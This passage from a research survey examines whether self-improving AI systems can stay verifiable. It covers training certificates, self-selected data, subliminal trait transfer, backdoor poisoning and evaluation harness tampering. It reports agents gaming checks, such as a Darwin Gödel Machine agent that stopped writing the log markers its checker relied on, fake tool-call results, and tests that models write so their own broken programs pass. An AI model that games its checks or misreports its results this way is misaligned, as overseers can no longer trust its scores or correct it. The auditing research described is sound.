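| Witnesses, by Liu and Sharma | The replayed updates followed the declared rule and data | The signing program on the trainer's machine | 2.02 billion weights | At most about 1%, at a 1% replay rate |
| ReplayAudit, by Xia and colleagues | The replayed steps match the sealed records exactly | That the trainer couldn't predict the selection | 14 billion weights for replay, 7 billion for a full audit | About 5%, with 10 of 200 steps selected |
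| *OVIG* | The replayed gradients are within the honest range | Most of the committee, and the calibration | A Qwen3 model | At most the share of stretches replayed |
| VeriLoRA | Each proven step followed the encoded rule | The cryptography, and the encoding of the rule | 13 billion weights, one step at a time | Nearly 100%, if the trainer proves every step |

Only VeriLoRA and repeating the whole run reliably cover the single-step case. VeriLoRA takes about 1,000 times as much computation as training, far more than repeating the run. In *Optimistic verifiable training by controlling hardware nondeterminism*, an auditor retrains the model and stores the weights in a Merkle tree. If the auditor's result differs from the trainer's, the two compare their records at the halfway point, then at the midpoint of whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. For a run as long as Open-1B's,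 17 comparisons are enough to find the first step on which they disagree. A referee then has to replay only that step.

This method requires the auditor to repeat the full training run, see the data, and be able to reproduce the trainer's results exactly. It still works if most auditors are lazy or dishonest, as long as one honest auditor repeats the run and the referee is fair. If a self-improving system makes many short fine-tuning runs, outsiders could fully repeat the ones whose results it keeps and use sampling only for runs that are too large to repeat.

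Trusted hardware could also monitor every step at much lower cost than a proof, but outsiders would have to trust the chipmaker.

### When the system rewrites the update rule

All of these schemes check a run against a rule fixed before the run began. Liu and Sharma put the rule's hash in the first record, and *OVIG* publishes the whole task in advance. Zero-knowledge proofs of training essentially build the training algorithm into the proof or the program that checks it, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025). A self-improving system may replace the rule between runs.

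Suppose version 1 of a system trains under rule A and then writes rule B, which it uses to train version 2. Even a flawless certificate for the second run shows only that the training followed rule B, not that version 1 wrote rule B or that anyone approved it. *SciCheck* has the same gap with human researchers, who post a new plan for each attempt. It checks the run against the plan but doesn't check how the researchers arrived at the plan.

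An auditor could close part of the gap by linking three pieces of evidence:

1. The certificate for the first run identifies version 1's weights.
2. The log of self-modifications contains the prompt and output with which version 1 wrote rule B, and the auditor replays that output.
3. The certificate for the second run shows that it started from version 1's weights and used rule B.

If the hashes match at each link, the auditor can trace version 2 back through the rule change, but someone still has to decide whether rule B is acceptable.

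Changing the update rule is easier in some schemes than in others. Witnesses accepts any rule that compiles into a self-contained program, so rule B needs only a new first record. Liu and Sharma limit the program's size because training data hidden inside a rule could teach the model things that the data record doesn't show. That limit could become a problem if a system invented an optimizer that was itself a neural network. The rule would then contain trained weights, which would need their own certified history.

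*OVIG* may also need a new calibration when the rule changes. One calibration worked across different datasets, text lengths and GPUs, but a different optimizer could change how much honest gradients differ. The paper treats calibration as something done once and leaves it out of the 14.3%. A system that rewrote its rule every day might need a new calibration every day. The system also couldn't be allowed to do the calibration, because a range that is too wide would let false steps pass.

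A zero-knowledge prover needs equations for every operation in the new rule. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues plan a single checking program that would work for any model built from a fixed set of operations. Their design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, so it would leave much of what self-improving systems do unchecked.

Under the proposal, the developer could commit before training to limits such as a maximum amount of computing or a ban on certain kinds of training data. Each training step's proof would include a running total and fail if that total exceeded the limit. A system could then be free to rewrite its update rule, as long as the new rule stayed within limits that the system couldn't edit. But the proposed totals cover only one training run. Something outside the system would have to carry them forward, or each new run would start again from zero.

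## Data that the system selects or writes for itself

A certificate for a training run can identify the data the run used. In a self-improving system, an earlier version may have chosen or written that data, so an auditor also needs to know how.

### What systems do to their own data

A system can filter existing text, change how much of its training data comes from each source, write new examples, or grade its own answers and learn from the grades. The overview *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) also includes data that a model collects by acting, such as the results of code it runs.

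In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), a model reads a passage, writes training examples about it and can also choose some training settings. When the model answered questions about the passages without seeing them, training on these examples raised its accuracy from 33.5% to 47.0%. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that people still set the training method. In *DataChef* (2026), a model writes the whole data pipeline as a program.

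*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) uses a finished model to prepare the text that a new model learns from. The software cuts documents into chunks of 128 tokens. For each chunk, the finished model writes an improved version and the new model writes several attempts. A judge model compares these with the original, and the training update favors the winner. The rewriting and judging are automatic, but people chose the source text, wrote the prompts and decided what counts as safe or good. Compared with ordinary pretraining, factuality improved by 36.2% and safety by 18.5%.

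*MM-DataLoop* (Peng, Ju and colleagues, 2026) describes an Alibaba system in which people play a larger part. The system went through 34 versions of a training set for a small model that handles images and text. Scripts test the model and edit the data, a language model helps diagnose errors and propose the next edit, and researchers share in the decisions. The model's average score on five benchmarks rose from 57.72 to 63.04. Every round starts from the same original weights, so whatever the system has learned passes to the next round through the data and a memory of written rules. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes a loop that gives more of this work to software. AI subagents sort a model's failures, set quotas for new examples, write the examples and screen them for leaked test questions.

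### Why a list of files isn't enough

A list of hashes identifies a dataset but doesn't show where it came from. To check its origin, an auditor has to repeat the filtering or writing, which requires the model that did it, its prompt and settings, and its random draws. Verifying each dataset that the system selects or writes therefore requires an earlier checkpoint.

At Meta, the new model writes some of the training text during the run. Its weights keep changing as it writes, so an auditor can regenerate that text only by replaying the training exactly. In the safety experiments, a larger model labeled passages as safe or unsafe eight times with different random seeds, and the researchers trained the judge partly on the passages where all eight labels agreed. The judge then graded each attempt five times for safety and five times for quality, with a setting that lets the answers vary. Reproducing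 the grades requires the larger model, the judge and all of those random draws.

Peng and colleagues keep better records than most. For each rule in the system's memory, they record the rounds that support or contradict it, and they keep retired rules on file for audits. Yet they identify the model that wrote the new examples from a default setting in the available code, which shows only which model the software would have used if nobody had changed the setting. The model's identity matters because different models make different choices. In *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (2026), the agent's choice of training data sources varied with the language model that ran it.

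### A two-generation example

Suppose model A grades a million documents from 1 to 10, five times each, and a document's score is its average grade. The top tenth will train model B. There are 92,000 documents with scores above 8.2 and another 14,000 with exactly 8.2, so the software takes all 92,000 and picks 8,000 of the 14,000 at random. After training, B looks at its own test failures and rewrites the scoring rule to favor documents with worked examples. B will use the new rule to select the data for model C.

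| Step | Needed to repeat it | Needed to explain it |
|---|---|---|
| A scores the documents | A's weights, all million documents, the prompt, settings, seeds, software and hardware | The scoring rule and the document's five grades |
| Software picks the top tenth | All million scores, the rule for ties and its seed | The document's score, the cutoff and the result of any draw |
| The selected documents train B | The documents in order, the starting weights, the training code, settings and seeds | The reason for using a tenth of the documents |
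| B rewrites the scoring rule | B's weights, the prompt, the test failures, settings and seeds | Both versions of the rule, the alternatives B tried and who approved the change |

If the developer keeps the grades that model A gave the documents, anyone can repeat the selection without A. Checking that A actually gave those grades requires its weights. An auditor who has them can regrade a sample. If 250 of the 100,000 selected documents had false grades, the auditor would have to regrade about 1,800 documents at random for a 99% chance of finding at least one.

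The developer also has to keep the 900,000 rejected documents, because whether a document ranks in the top tenth depends on the other documents in the pool. Adding a million worthless documents would double the number selected and let in documents that had narrowly missed the cutoff. The developer should therefore commit to the pool before A scores it.

A document in C's training set may never have gone through A. B's rule favored it, but B wrote that rule after training on documents that A had selected, so a full explanation of why the document was included still requires A. If the loop continued for 50 generations, explaining the last dataset could require 50 old checkpoints.

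### Used, left out, or chosen for a reason

An auditor can ask whether a run used a given document, whether it used anything else, and why the system chose that document. Existing methods answer the first question best. The statistical tests described earlier can show that a model trained on declared data, and some certificates let a reader look up an exact passage. It is harder to show that the run used nothing else. An exact replay of the whole run or a proof of every step can show this, but sampled replays easily miss a few extra documents.

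None of these methods explains why a document was included. To find out, an auditor needs the selection records and the model that made the selection. Even then, a record that the document scored 8.4 against a cutoff of 8.2 shows only how the rule worked, not whether it was sensible. A model's written reasons for a grade may also differ from the real ones.

A recorded reason for a choice also doesn't show that the choice helped. Peng and colleagues compared eight versions from their guided search with two sets of eight random ones. The guided search found the best single version, but the random versions had higher average scores. Even if an auditor finds a sound diagnosis and a matching edit in the log, the gain might have come from trying many versions and keeping the best.

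### Traits in harmless-looking data

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from one model to another through data that appear unrelated to it. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the original experiments by Cloud and colleagues (2025). The researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They filtered the output and trained a "student", another copy of the same model, on what was left. The student then named the owl as its favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Misaligned behavior also passed through numbers, even after the researchers removed those with negative associations.

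Gisler and colleagues had teacher models paraphrase ordinary sentences, and used a second model to discard any paraphrase that changed the meaning. A student model trained on paraphrases from a teacher that favored dolphins chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than a student of a neutral teacher. The difference was still 18.1 points when the sentences insulted dolphins. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals they tested.

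Later experiments involve more worrying traits. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model hacked a game, and students trained only on numbers from that teacher tried to hack in 58.3% of episodes. Students also acquired a back door from a teacher's numbers.

A model can pass on a trait by selecting data that it didn't write. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) started with 740,000 existing pairs of better and worse answers. They measured how much an instruction to be sycophantic raised a small model's preference for the better answer in each pair, and kept the 25,000 pairs with the largest increases. Training on these pairs made that model and four others more sycophantic than training on a random selection did. Model A's task in the example is very similar. Every document it selected could be genuine and look harmless, while the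 selection as a whole carried A's bias.

A judge's scores can carry a bias too. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had students write invented words or numbers, and a judge with a hidden favorite animal scored them. The students never saw any text from the judge. In 17 of 48 setups, the student's preferences clearly moved toward the judge's animal. A typical shift changed the relative odds of two animal names by only about 7%, and the shifts often had no visible effect on the student's answers. However, judges that favored rude or harsh answers did affect what students said.

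The main objection is that these effects are fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) found that the transfer disappeared when training updated all of a model's weights rather than the small added set that LoRA uses. The transfer also depended on the prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 50.4% of answers under the system prompt used in training and 12.9% with an empty one. Some of the original experiments used OpenAI's training service, whose method isn't public, so it's unclear whether LoRA explains those results too.

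Fragile effects can still be hard to rule out. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained chains of ten models, each on numbers generated by the one before. The share of answers that mentioned owls fell from 55.6% in the first generation to 21.1% in the tenth, and to zero when the researchers removed the usual system prompt. But the models' internal activity was shifted in the same direction as the original teacher's. Adding a tenth-generation model's shift to an untrained copy made the copy mention owls, even without the prompt. The trait could therefore persist in a model whose answers didn't show it. The study covers one harmless trait in three chains, two of which the researchers chose because their teachers produced plenty of usable numbers.

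According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), existing methods for preventing such transfer require knowing the trait in advance. Hu and colleagues can sometimes detect a trait without that knowledge by searching for the instruction that best accounts for a dataset. In 18 of 20 runs on number data, their method identified the right animal. In effect, it recovers part of the reason behind a dataset from the data alone. They tested it only on datasets built to carry a trait, and it may find only the strongest trait.

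Other traits are harder to catch. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) passed sycophancy to student models at about 63% of the teacher's strength, and four kinds of audit failed to detect it. Madl concludes that the best protection against such behavior is control over the training pipeline and records of where the data came from. Gisler and colleagues also suggest testing the model that generated the data. This is a good reason to keep model A, because auditors may find a bias in A that they would never find by reading the documents it chose.

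### A few hundred poisoned documents

Some harmful documents are recognizable to a reader but too rare to find by chance. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, each on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and gibberish. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise wrote normally. The largest models needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest, although they trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

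For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. If the clean documents were as long as the poisoned ones, there would be about 155 million documents, and an auditor would have to read about 430,000 at random to have an even chance of seeing a poisoned one. Software can easily spot gibberish, but an attacker with another goal could write documents that look normal.

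A system that filters its own data could make such an attack easier or harder. The number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the data, so discarding nine-tenths of the clean text would make little difference. The outcome depends on how many of the 250 poisoned documents pass the filter. If A's rule rejected 60% of them, 100 would remain, which was too few in these experiments. If the attacker knew what A's rule accepted, all 250 might pass. Further training on clean data can weaken a back door. In a separate test, a back door that switched the model from English to German slowly faded with such training.

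### Are changes to data riskier than changes to algorithms?

Quintin Pope, summarizing work with Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler, tentatively argues that self-improvement through data is riskier than self-improvement through algorithms, for three reasons. A model's behavior comes mostly from its data, whereas a new architecture or optimizer rarely pushes a model toward particular values. Models could curate data while they were still poor at AI research. And a new algorithm is unlikely to stop existing safety training from working.

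Pope's example is a model that cleans its own training data by removing "factually implausible" texts. If it has a slight bias against some group, it will remove favorable texts about that group more often than unfavorable ones, and the next model will be more biased. If each round raised the ratio of unfavorable to favorable texts by 10%, the ratio after ten rounds would be about 2.6 times the original.

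Experiments so far give little support to this kind of compounding. In the owl chains, the share of answers that mentioned owls fell by about 10% per generation on average. Vo and colleagues also cite work by Roe and colleagues in which seven traits mostly faded or held steady over repeated rounds of training. In the rare runs where a trait grew, the model's writing got worse. But both studies restarted from the original model in every round, so a system that kept training the same weights might behave differently. Neither study tested a biased filter like Pope's.

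Pope's second reason is partly out of date. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, although Chen and colleagues report that choosing which problems matter is still a bottleneck. The first reason depends on what counts as data and what counts as the algorithm. Pope counts the loss function, which defines what training rewards, as part of the algorithm. By that definition, the judges in Kim and Choi's experiments were part of the algorithm, and they did pass on preferences. Chen and colleagues make a more useful distinction in their survey. They find that training on self-made data works where the answers can be checked, as in code and mathematics, and gets worse where they can't.

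A new kernel may threaten recursive verifiability more than a change to the training data does, even if the data change has a greater effect on the model's values. Training can still be repeated if the data change is fully logged, but a new kernel may make every later run impossible to reproduce.

### Who owns self-made data

In a 2025 paper on data governance, Hatta worries about what happens when a system makes data decisions that people used to make. It might collect data in ways that existing consent rules don't cover, keep or discard records by its own criteria, or gradually extend the access it started with. Such systems might also exchange data in formats people can't read. A log of finished datasets would leave out much of this, because it wouldn't show what the system had looked at and thrown away.

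In the paper, Hatta also asks who owns the data that a system makes while improving itself: the developers, the people whose data it learned from, or even the system. Hatta leaves this open, noting that the usual ideas of authorship are hard to apply. The question is more pressing under the requirements in the 2026 paper, because developers must be able to disclose such data to meet them. Hatta tentatively proposes in that paper a duty like copyleft, under which developers would release the data a system makes on terms that let others reproduce the system.

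If nobody holds the copyright in text that a machine wrote, a copyleft license can't impose the duty, which would have to come from a law or a contract. The 100,000 filtered documents in the example belong to the people who wrote them, and A's high scores give the developer no right to publish them. Hatta notes that many training sets contain personal or copyrighted material that developers can't legally pass on. In that case, the developer could publish the hashes and scores so that outsiders could check which documents had passed the cutoff, but outsiders would need to get the text elsewhere to regrade any of them.

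## Changes to the tests that judge the system

The evaluation harness produces the evidence for keeping or discarding every other change. A bad change to the harness therefore makes the evidence for every later change unreliable, however carefully the developer records them. This differs from a bad change to the training data, which damages whatever the system learns from that data.

Logs and replay are not enough to catch a bad change to a test. Suppose an edit makes the harness record 100% accuracy whatever the candidate does. The log can contain the edit, all the hashes can match, and an outsider who reruns the test will also get 100%. The system may even satisfy recursive verifiability, since outsiders can reproduce and audit it as well as before. Replay confirms that the harness produced the score, but someone has to read the harness to learn that the score doesn't depend on what the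 candidate does.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine's perfect score

Zhang and colleagues found a real case in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its language model sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool call and its result without calling the tool. In one example, the text showed six tests passing when the model had run none. The researchers had the machine evolve for 150 rounds to fix this, scoring each agent from 0 to 2 on three programming tasks.

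To detect fake tool calls, the agent's code wrote markers into its log whenever a tool really ran. A checker searched the model's own text for these markers, which would appear there only if the model was imitating a tool call.

One agent scored 1.67 out of 2.0 by legitimate means, such as removing fake tool results from the model's output. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, because its code no longer wrote the markers the checker looked for, although its instructions said not to change them. The checker therefore found nothing, even though the original problem remained.

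The researchers had hidden the checker's code from the agents during self-modification, and gaming occurred more often without this precaution. But the checker still relied on markers that the agents' own code wrote, so a harness has to collect its own evidence. The agent that gamed the check may not have been trying to cheat. Its edit replaced the markers with a more structured log format, which looks like ordinary tidying.

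### Five roles and seven obligations

*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, by Wang, Zhang and Shao, classifies such edits by where they occur and what they break. An edit can affect one of five roles: execution (running a candidate), evaluation (scoring it), selection (choosing what to keep), recording (saving versions and results) or propagation (supplying versions, records or memory to later rounds).

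An edit counts as tampering if it violates one of seven obligations:

- Measurement validity: the score measures what it is supposed to measure.
- Representational fidelity: the record matches what happened.
- Procedural integrity: each calculation or decision follows the agreed procedure.
- Authorization and access boundaries: the system stays within its permissions, for example by not reading held-out answers.
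- Protected artifact and state integrity: protected files, such as the code that computes rewards, stay intact.
- Provenance and source attribution: each result belongs to the version, run and source named in the record.
- Required-set completeness: nothing required is missing, such as a test.

An edit that overwrites a computed accuracy before it is saved falls under recording and violates representational fidelity. Deleting difficult tests to raise the pass rate violates completeness.

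These definitions don't depend on intent or on whether the score went up. An auditor can therefore judge an edit from the code alone, but a count of tampering will include careless mistakes. Wang, Zhang and Shao use "harness" for all the software around the model, so some of the edits they count are outside the evaluation harness.

### How well AI auditors find tampering

Edits in real runs aren't labeled as tampering or legitimate, so Wang, Zhang and Shao planted edits with known labels. They took recorded changes from the Darwin Gödel Machine, Hyperagents and AFlow, which searches for better ways to organize a series of model calls. They then had OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol add one to five pairs of edits to each change. The two edits in a pair go in the same place and seem to do the same job, but only one violates an obligation. An auditor therefore can't do well by recognizing GPT's coding style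 or by flagging everything that touches the scores. People checked a subset of the pairs.

In the classification task, the auditor sees the whole change and decides whether certain lines are tampering. Claude Opus 5 did best, with 90.4% accuracy, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

Localization is harder because the auditor has to find the lines itself. GPT 5.6 Sol found 86.7% of the bad edits and wrongly flagged 9.3% of the harmless ones. Gemini 3.7 Flash wrongly flagged 0.2% of the harmless edits but found only 24.8% of the bad ones. A small model trained for the task found 83.4% of the bad edits, but it also flagged 81.2% of the harmless ones, so a person using it would have to review more than 80% of the edits.

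The auditors were worse at explaining what was wrong. In localization, none identified the right role for more than 53.3% of the bad edits, or the right obligation for more than 61.3%. The GPT models may have had an advantage because a GPT model wrote the edits, but Claude still came first in classification.

### Tampering in published runs

Wang, Zhang and Shao then audited the public records of five systems with GPT 5.6 Luna, which costs about 3% as much as Sol for localization. Luna had found 74.9% of the planted bad edits and flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones.

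| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration | Average findings carried by the final best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| Hyperagents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Unknown |

ADAS designs new agents using an archive of earlier ones, but its public records don't show which agent descended from which. ScientistOne automates research, and its agents change their workspaces, but it doesn't rewrite its own harness.

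In Hyperagents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, some findings from the first ten iterations remained in the final agents after runs of 80 to 100 iterations. AFlow's shorter runs accumulated very little, and some of its final agents had no findings.

The kind of tampering also varied by system. Evaluation accounted for 59% of the findings in Hyperagents, execution for 42% in ADAS, and recording for 30% in the Darwin Gödel Machine. An audit limited to the scoring code would miss many of these findings.

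The percentages can't be taken at face value, because Luna's false-alarm rate applies to each harmless edit and one iteration can contain many edits. If an honest change contains three edits like the harmless ones in the test, and Luna's errors are independent, Luna would flag at least one of them about 18% of the time, enough to account for AFlow's entire rate. False alarms alone would explain the Darwin Gödel Machine's rate if each iteration contained about 15 such edits, and ADAS's rate if each contained about 29.

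The true rates could also be higher, because Luna missed a quarter of the planted edits, and ordinary edits probably cause fewer false alarms than edits designed to resemble tampering. Wang, Zhang and Shao checked only a sample of Luna's output by hand. Their audit makes it likely that tampering is common in several of these systems, but the exact rates are uncertain. The persistence figures are uncertain too, because a harmless edit that Luna flagged by mistake can also survive to the end of a run.

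A run can contain tampering and still produce real improvement. Zhang and colleagues took the best agent that the Darwin Gödel Machine had evolved on SWE-bench and tested it on Polyglot, which that run had not used. The agent scored 28.9%, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. The best agent from the Polyglot run showed a smaller gain on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with the original agent's 20.0%. These results are better evidence of improvement than the scores that guided the search.

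### How an honest test can mislead

Selection can produce false gains even when the harness stays the same, because every test score is partly luck. Suppose a loop tries 99 changes that make no difference, and keeps a change whenever it scores higher than the current version. Including the original, there are 100 scores that differ only by luck. The second has a 1 in 2 chance of being the highest so far, the third a 1 in 3 chance, and so on, so the loop keeps 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2 useless changes on average.

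Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate that, if luck follows a bell curve, the system will seem to improve by an expected 2.51 standard deviations after 99 useless changes. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, that would be a false gain of about 3.8 points, and the expected gain on fresh tests would be zero. The false gain may be smaller in practice because versions that take the same test share some of their luck.

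Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for users of the algorithm-designing system AlphaEvolve, recommends fixing random seeds and doing a final check of the winning algorithms on held-out data. Fixed seeds make every score repeatable, including lucky ones, so only the held-out check can reveal that an algorithm scored well by luck.

Reusing a test set also lets a system adapt to it. Suppose a coding agent learns that it failed several tasks about dates and adds a tool for handling dates. The tool is useful if dates are common in real work, but they may be common only in the test set. The Darwin Gödel Machine is exposed to this problem because each parent agent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts before proposing a change.

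### Reusing a test set safely

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called REUSE for making many decisions with one test set. REUSE limits the risk of false promotions, which are changes that the loop keeps even though they don't improve performance on the wider population of tasks.

1. The system proposes several candidates, using its own development data and the earlier decisions.
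2. REUSE runs each candidate and the current version on the same hidden tasks. It counts only the tasks where one succeeds and the other fails.
3. A candidate that was no better would win at most half of these on average, like a coin landing heads. REUSE calculates the chance of getting at least as many wins by luck.
4. If this chance is below a set limit, the candidate passes. REUSE promotes the passing candidate with the largest gain and tells the system only which candidate it promoted, if any.

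The system still learns a little from each decision, so the limit has to allow for every sequence of decisions that could have occurred. If REUSE has promoted two candidates in ten rounds of eight candidates each, there are 45 ways to choose the two rounds and 64 ways to choose the two candidates, which gives 2,880 possible histories. Each history could lead to eight different candidates in round 11, which makes 23,040 possible comparisons.

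REUSE divides the permitted risk among all of them. If α is the permitted chance of any false promotion in the whole run, t is the round, p is the number of earlier promotions and K is the number of candidates per round, each comparison gets

δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ⁺¹]

where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose the p rounds with promotions. With α = 5%, each comparison gets about 0.16% in the first round. In round 11, after two promotions, it gets about one in 730 million.

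REUSE uses part of δ for the coin-flip test and the rest to estimate the size of the improvement. Suppose it splits δ equally, and a candidate and the current version get different results on 40 tasks. The candidate then has to win 31 of them in the first round and 39 in round 11.

This strictness makes REUSE miss small improvements. If two versions get different results on a fraction d of n test tasks, the smallest improvement REUSE can reliably detect is about √(2d ln(2/δ)/n). For d = 10% and 2,000 tasks, that is 2.7 percentage points in the first round and 4.6 in round 11. With 10,000 tasks, those limits fall to 1.2 and 2.1 points.

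In the experiment, a small language model edited programs that predict a type of forest cover. The researchers did 30 runs of 200 rounds each for every size of test set, and used 50,000 separate examples to identify false promotions. With 2,000 test examples, a loop that kept the best-scoring candidate made about 390 promotions, of which 75 were false. The worst method they tested had a false-promotion rate of 20.7%. REUSE made about 96 promotions, and none were false.

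However, the final programs were almost equally good. Simply keeping the best score improved them by 7.04 points and REUSE by 7.02, so the false promotions had done little lasting harm. In this experiment, the advantage of REUSE was a more trustworthy record, in which each promotion was strong evidence of a real improvement. Such a record matters more to an auditor than to a developer who only wants the best final program.

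The experiment covers only one simple task. The guarantee also requires that the hidden tasks represent the real ones and that nothing about them leaks. Hatta's log could cause a leak if its entries contain test scores that the system can read, giving the system much more information than REUSE allows. Sun and colleagues keep their running estimate of the improvement for auditors and hide it from the system. A developer would have to hide the test scores in the log in the same way.

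### What published studies test

Of the 90 studies in Chen, Zhu and Zheng's census, 54 tested the final system on tasks that weren't used to select it. Fourteen used their test tasks for selection as well, for example to pick the best checkpoint. Five used held-out tasks for only part of their main result, eight didn't explain how they separated test tasks from selection tasks, and nine reported results only on the development tasks.

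The true share may be lower than 60%, since it was 45% in the human-checked sample. Both figures are well above the 22% of studies that evaluated repeated runs.

Fresh tasks don't help much if the grader makes the same mistakes as the judge inside the loop. In one experiment that Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe, a model's own judge passed 72% of its answers at first and 94% later, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families also accepted many of the wrong answers. In 14 of the 90 studies, the system changed its own evaluator, scoring rubric or tests, and eight of those studies reported no fixed outside reference for the changes.

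To show that the improvement procedure itself has become better, researchers have to run the old and new procedures from the same starting point with equal budgets. Only 4 of the 26 studies that claimed a better procedure did this. Seven others compared a system that could change its procedure with one that couldn't. This comparison can show whether being able to change the procedure helped over a whole run, but not whether the later procedure is better than the earlier one, because the two systems soon reach different states.

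The results can also be inconclusive. A system called AIDE² ran a discovered agent and a human-designed one three times each from the same start, and they finished at 0.780 and 0.782. If a system has changed its tests in the meantime, the researchers also have to choose one version for both procedures.

### Three ways to protect the tests

The simplest protection is to freeze the tests. The system can read them but can't change them, and the harness keeps the same hash throughout the run. Auditors can then compare scores from different rounds directly, and nobody can raise the pass rate by deleting tests.

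Frozen tests can still contain errors that a search will exploit. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe a robotics loop that accepted only changes that passed replays, trials in fresh scenes and a held-out task. The robot never completed its target task in 123 rounds. One check counted an object as reached if the robot came within a certain distance of it, and the robot learned to stop at exactly that distance.

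Another option is to let the system write its own tests but base the final decision on hidden tests that it can't see or change. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*. Seven language models each wrote programs to play five Atari games, one program per game, and could edit both the programs and their tests for ten rounds. All 35 final programs scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on their own tests, but 15 played worse than random moves. GPT-5.5's program for Seaquest scored 1.00 on its own tests but zero points in the game.

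None of this requires deliberate cheating, because a model that misunderstands the game will build the same misunderstanding into its tests. A rule that allowed the model only to make its tests stricter didn't help. On the game Breakout, four of the six models did worse with the rule than without it.

Guo and colleagues' method, SEAL, compares each new program with the current one in hidden games. If the new one is clearly worse, SEAL rejects it and restores the old program and the old tests. The model receives only SEAL's decision to accept or reject its change. On Breakout, SEAL improved the final scores of all six models. When the models were also given the hidden scores, five of the six did worse than when they received only the decision. However, the researchers ran each setup only three times, and the results varied widely.

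A smaller experiment gave each method the same number of attempts. The average Breakout score was 7.7 without protection, 13.9 when the model's own tests decided whether to restore the old version, and 15.4 with SEAL. Most of the gain therefore came from restoring the old version rather than from hiding the tests. SEAL can also make mistakes. In one run, its hidden score rose from 12.7 to 14.2 while the program's true performance fell from 17.6 to 13.8.

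The third option is to let the system change its tests, but only with approval. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, built a system that improves both its agents and the AI judges that grade them. It freezes each judge for a period called an epoch, then replaces it only if a new judge does better on a fixed set of examples with known results or human grades. After a replacement, the system discards every score that depended on the old judge, because scores from different judges aren't comparable.

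Approval here is automatic, so the protection comes from the fixed set of examples. If the system could edit that set, it could get any judge approved. An auditor also needs the discarded scores, so the log has to keep them even though the search doesn't use them.

The results are promising, but some depend on which graders are used. On programming tasks with objective tests, the system's best agent passed 82.1%, compared with 75.0% for a search with a fixed evaluator. Its best program for writing mathematical proofs scored 4.33 out of 7 on average, against 4.07 for a program designed by people. But the grading panel included the system's own grader, and without it the system's program scored 4.03 and the human-designed one 4.08.

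The gain in writing scientific papers doesn't depend on the system's own reviewer. With a similar amount of search, the panel accepted 38.8% of the papers from the new system and 21.8% from the fixed-evaluator search. Without the system's own reviewer, the rates were about 42% and 26%. The remaining reviewers were all AI systems too, so the results don't show that human experts would prefer the papers.

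### When frozen tests go stale

The main objection to frozen tests is that they stop being useful once a system passes nearly all of them, because they can't distinguish a good change from a better one. A frozen judge also keeps its biases. Iacob and colleagues found that one fixed AI reviewer accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as papers by people. Some tasks, such as writing a proof, have no direct benchmark to freeze.

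One reply is that old tests can still detect damage. If a system used to pass 99% of the tests and a change reduces that to 90%, the change has probably broken something. Old tests can therefore still be used to reject changes, even after they stop being useful for ranking candidates.

Overfitting to public tests has often been milder than worst-case predictions. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite studies that found this for the image benchmark ImageNet and for Kaggle's machine-learning competitions. This is only partly reassuring, because an automated system can try far more changes than a typical competitor and adapt to each result.

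The strongest reply is that outsiders could replace the tests on a schedule, or when scores get close to the maximum, while the system itself remains unable to change them. Sun and colleagues suggest refreshed test sets as future work, but their guarantee doesn't yet cover refreshed sets. Replacing the tests also makes earlier and later scores harder to compare. Pu and colleagues warn that when a system revises its evaluation criteria, a higher score may only reflect a change in what is being measured.

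When the tests change, an auditor can compare the old and new versions of the system by running both on both sets of tests. Suppose the old version scores 95% on the old tests and 60% on the new ones, while the new version scores 96% and 70%. The new version has improved on both, but in a log that showed only 95% followed by 70%, the change would look like a collapse. The auditor needs a saved copy of the old version to make this comparison, which is another reason to keep checkpoints.

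Hidden tests make outside auditing harder, because nobody can repeat a decision without the tests used to make it, and publishing them would let the system adapt to them. The developer could publish a hash of the tests before the run and release the tests after retiring them. Outsiders could then confirm that these were the original tests and repeat the old decisions. Until the release, they would have to trust whoever held the tests, so the developer shouldn't be the only holder.

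## Whether verifiability can survive every later change

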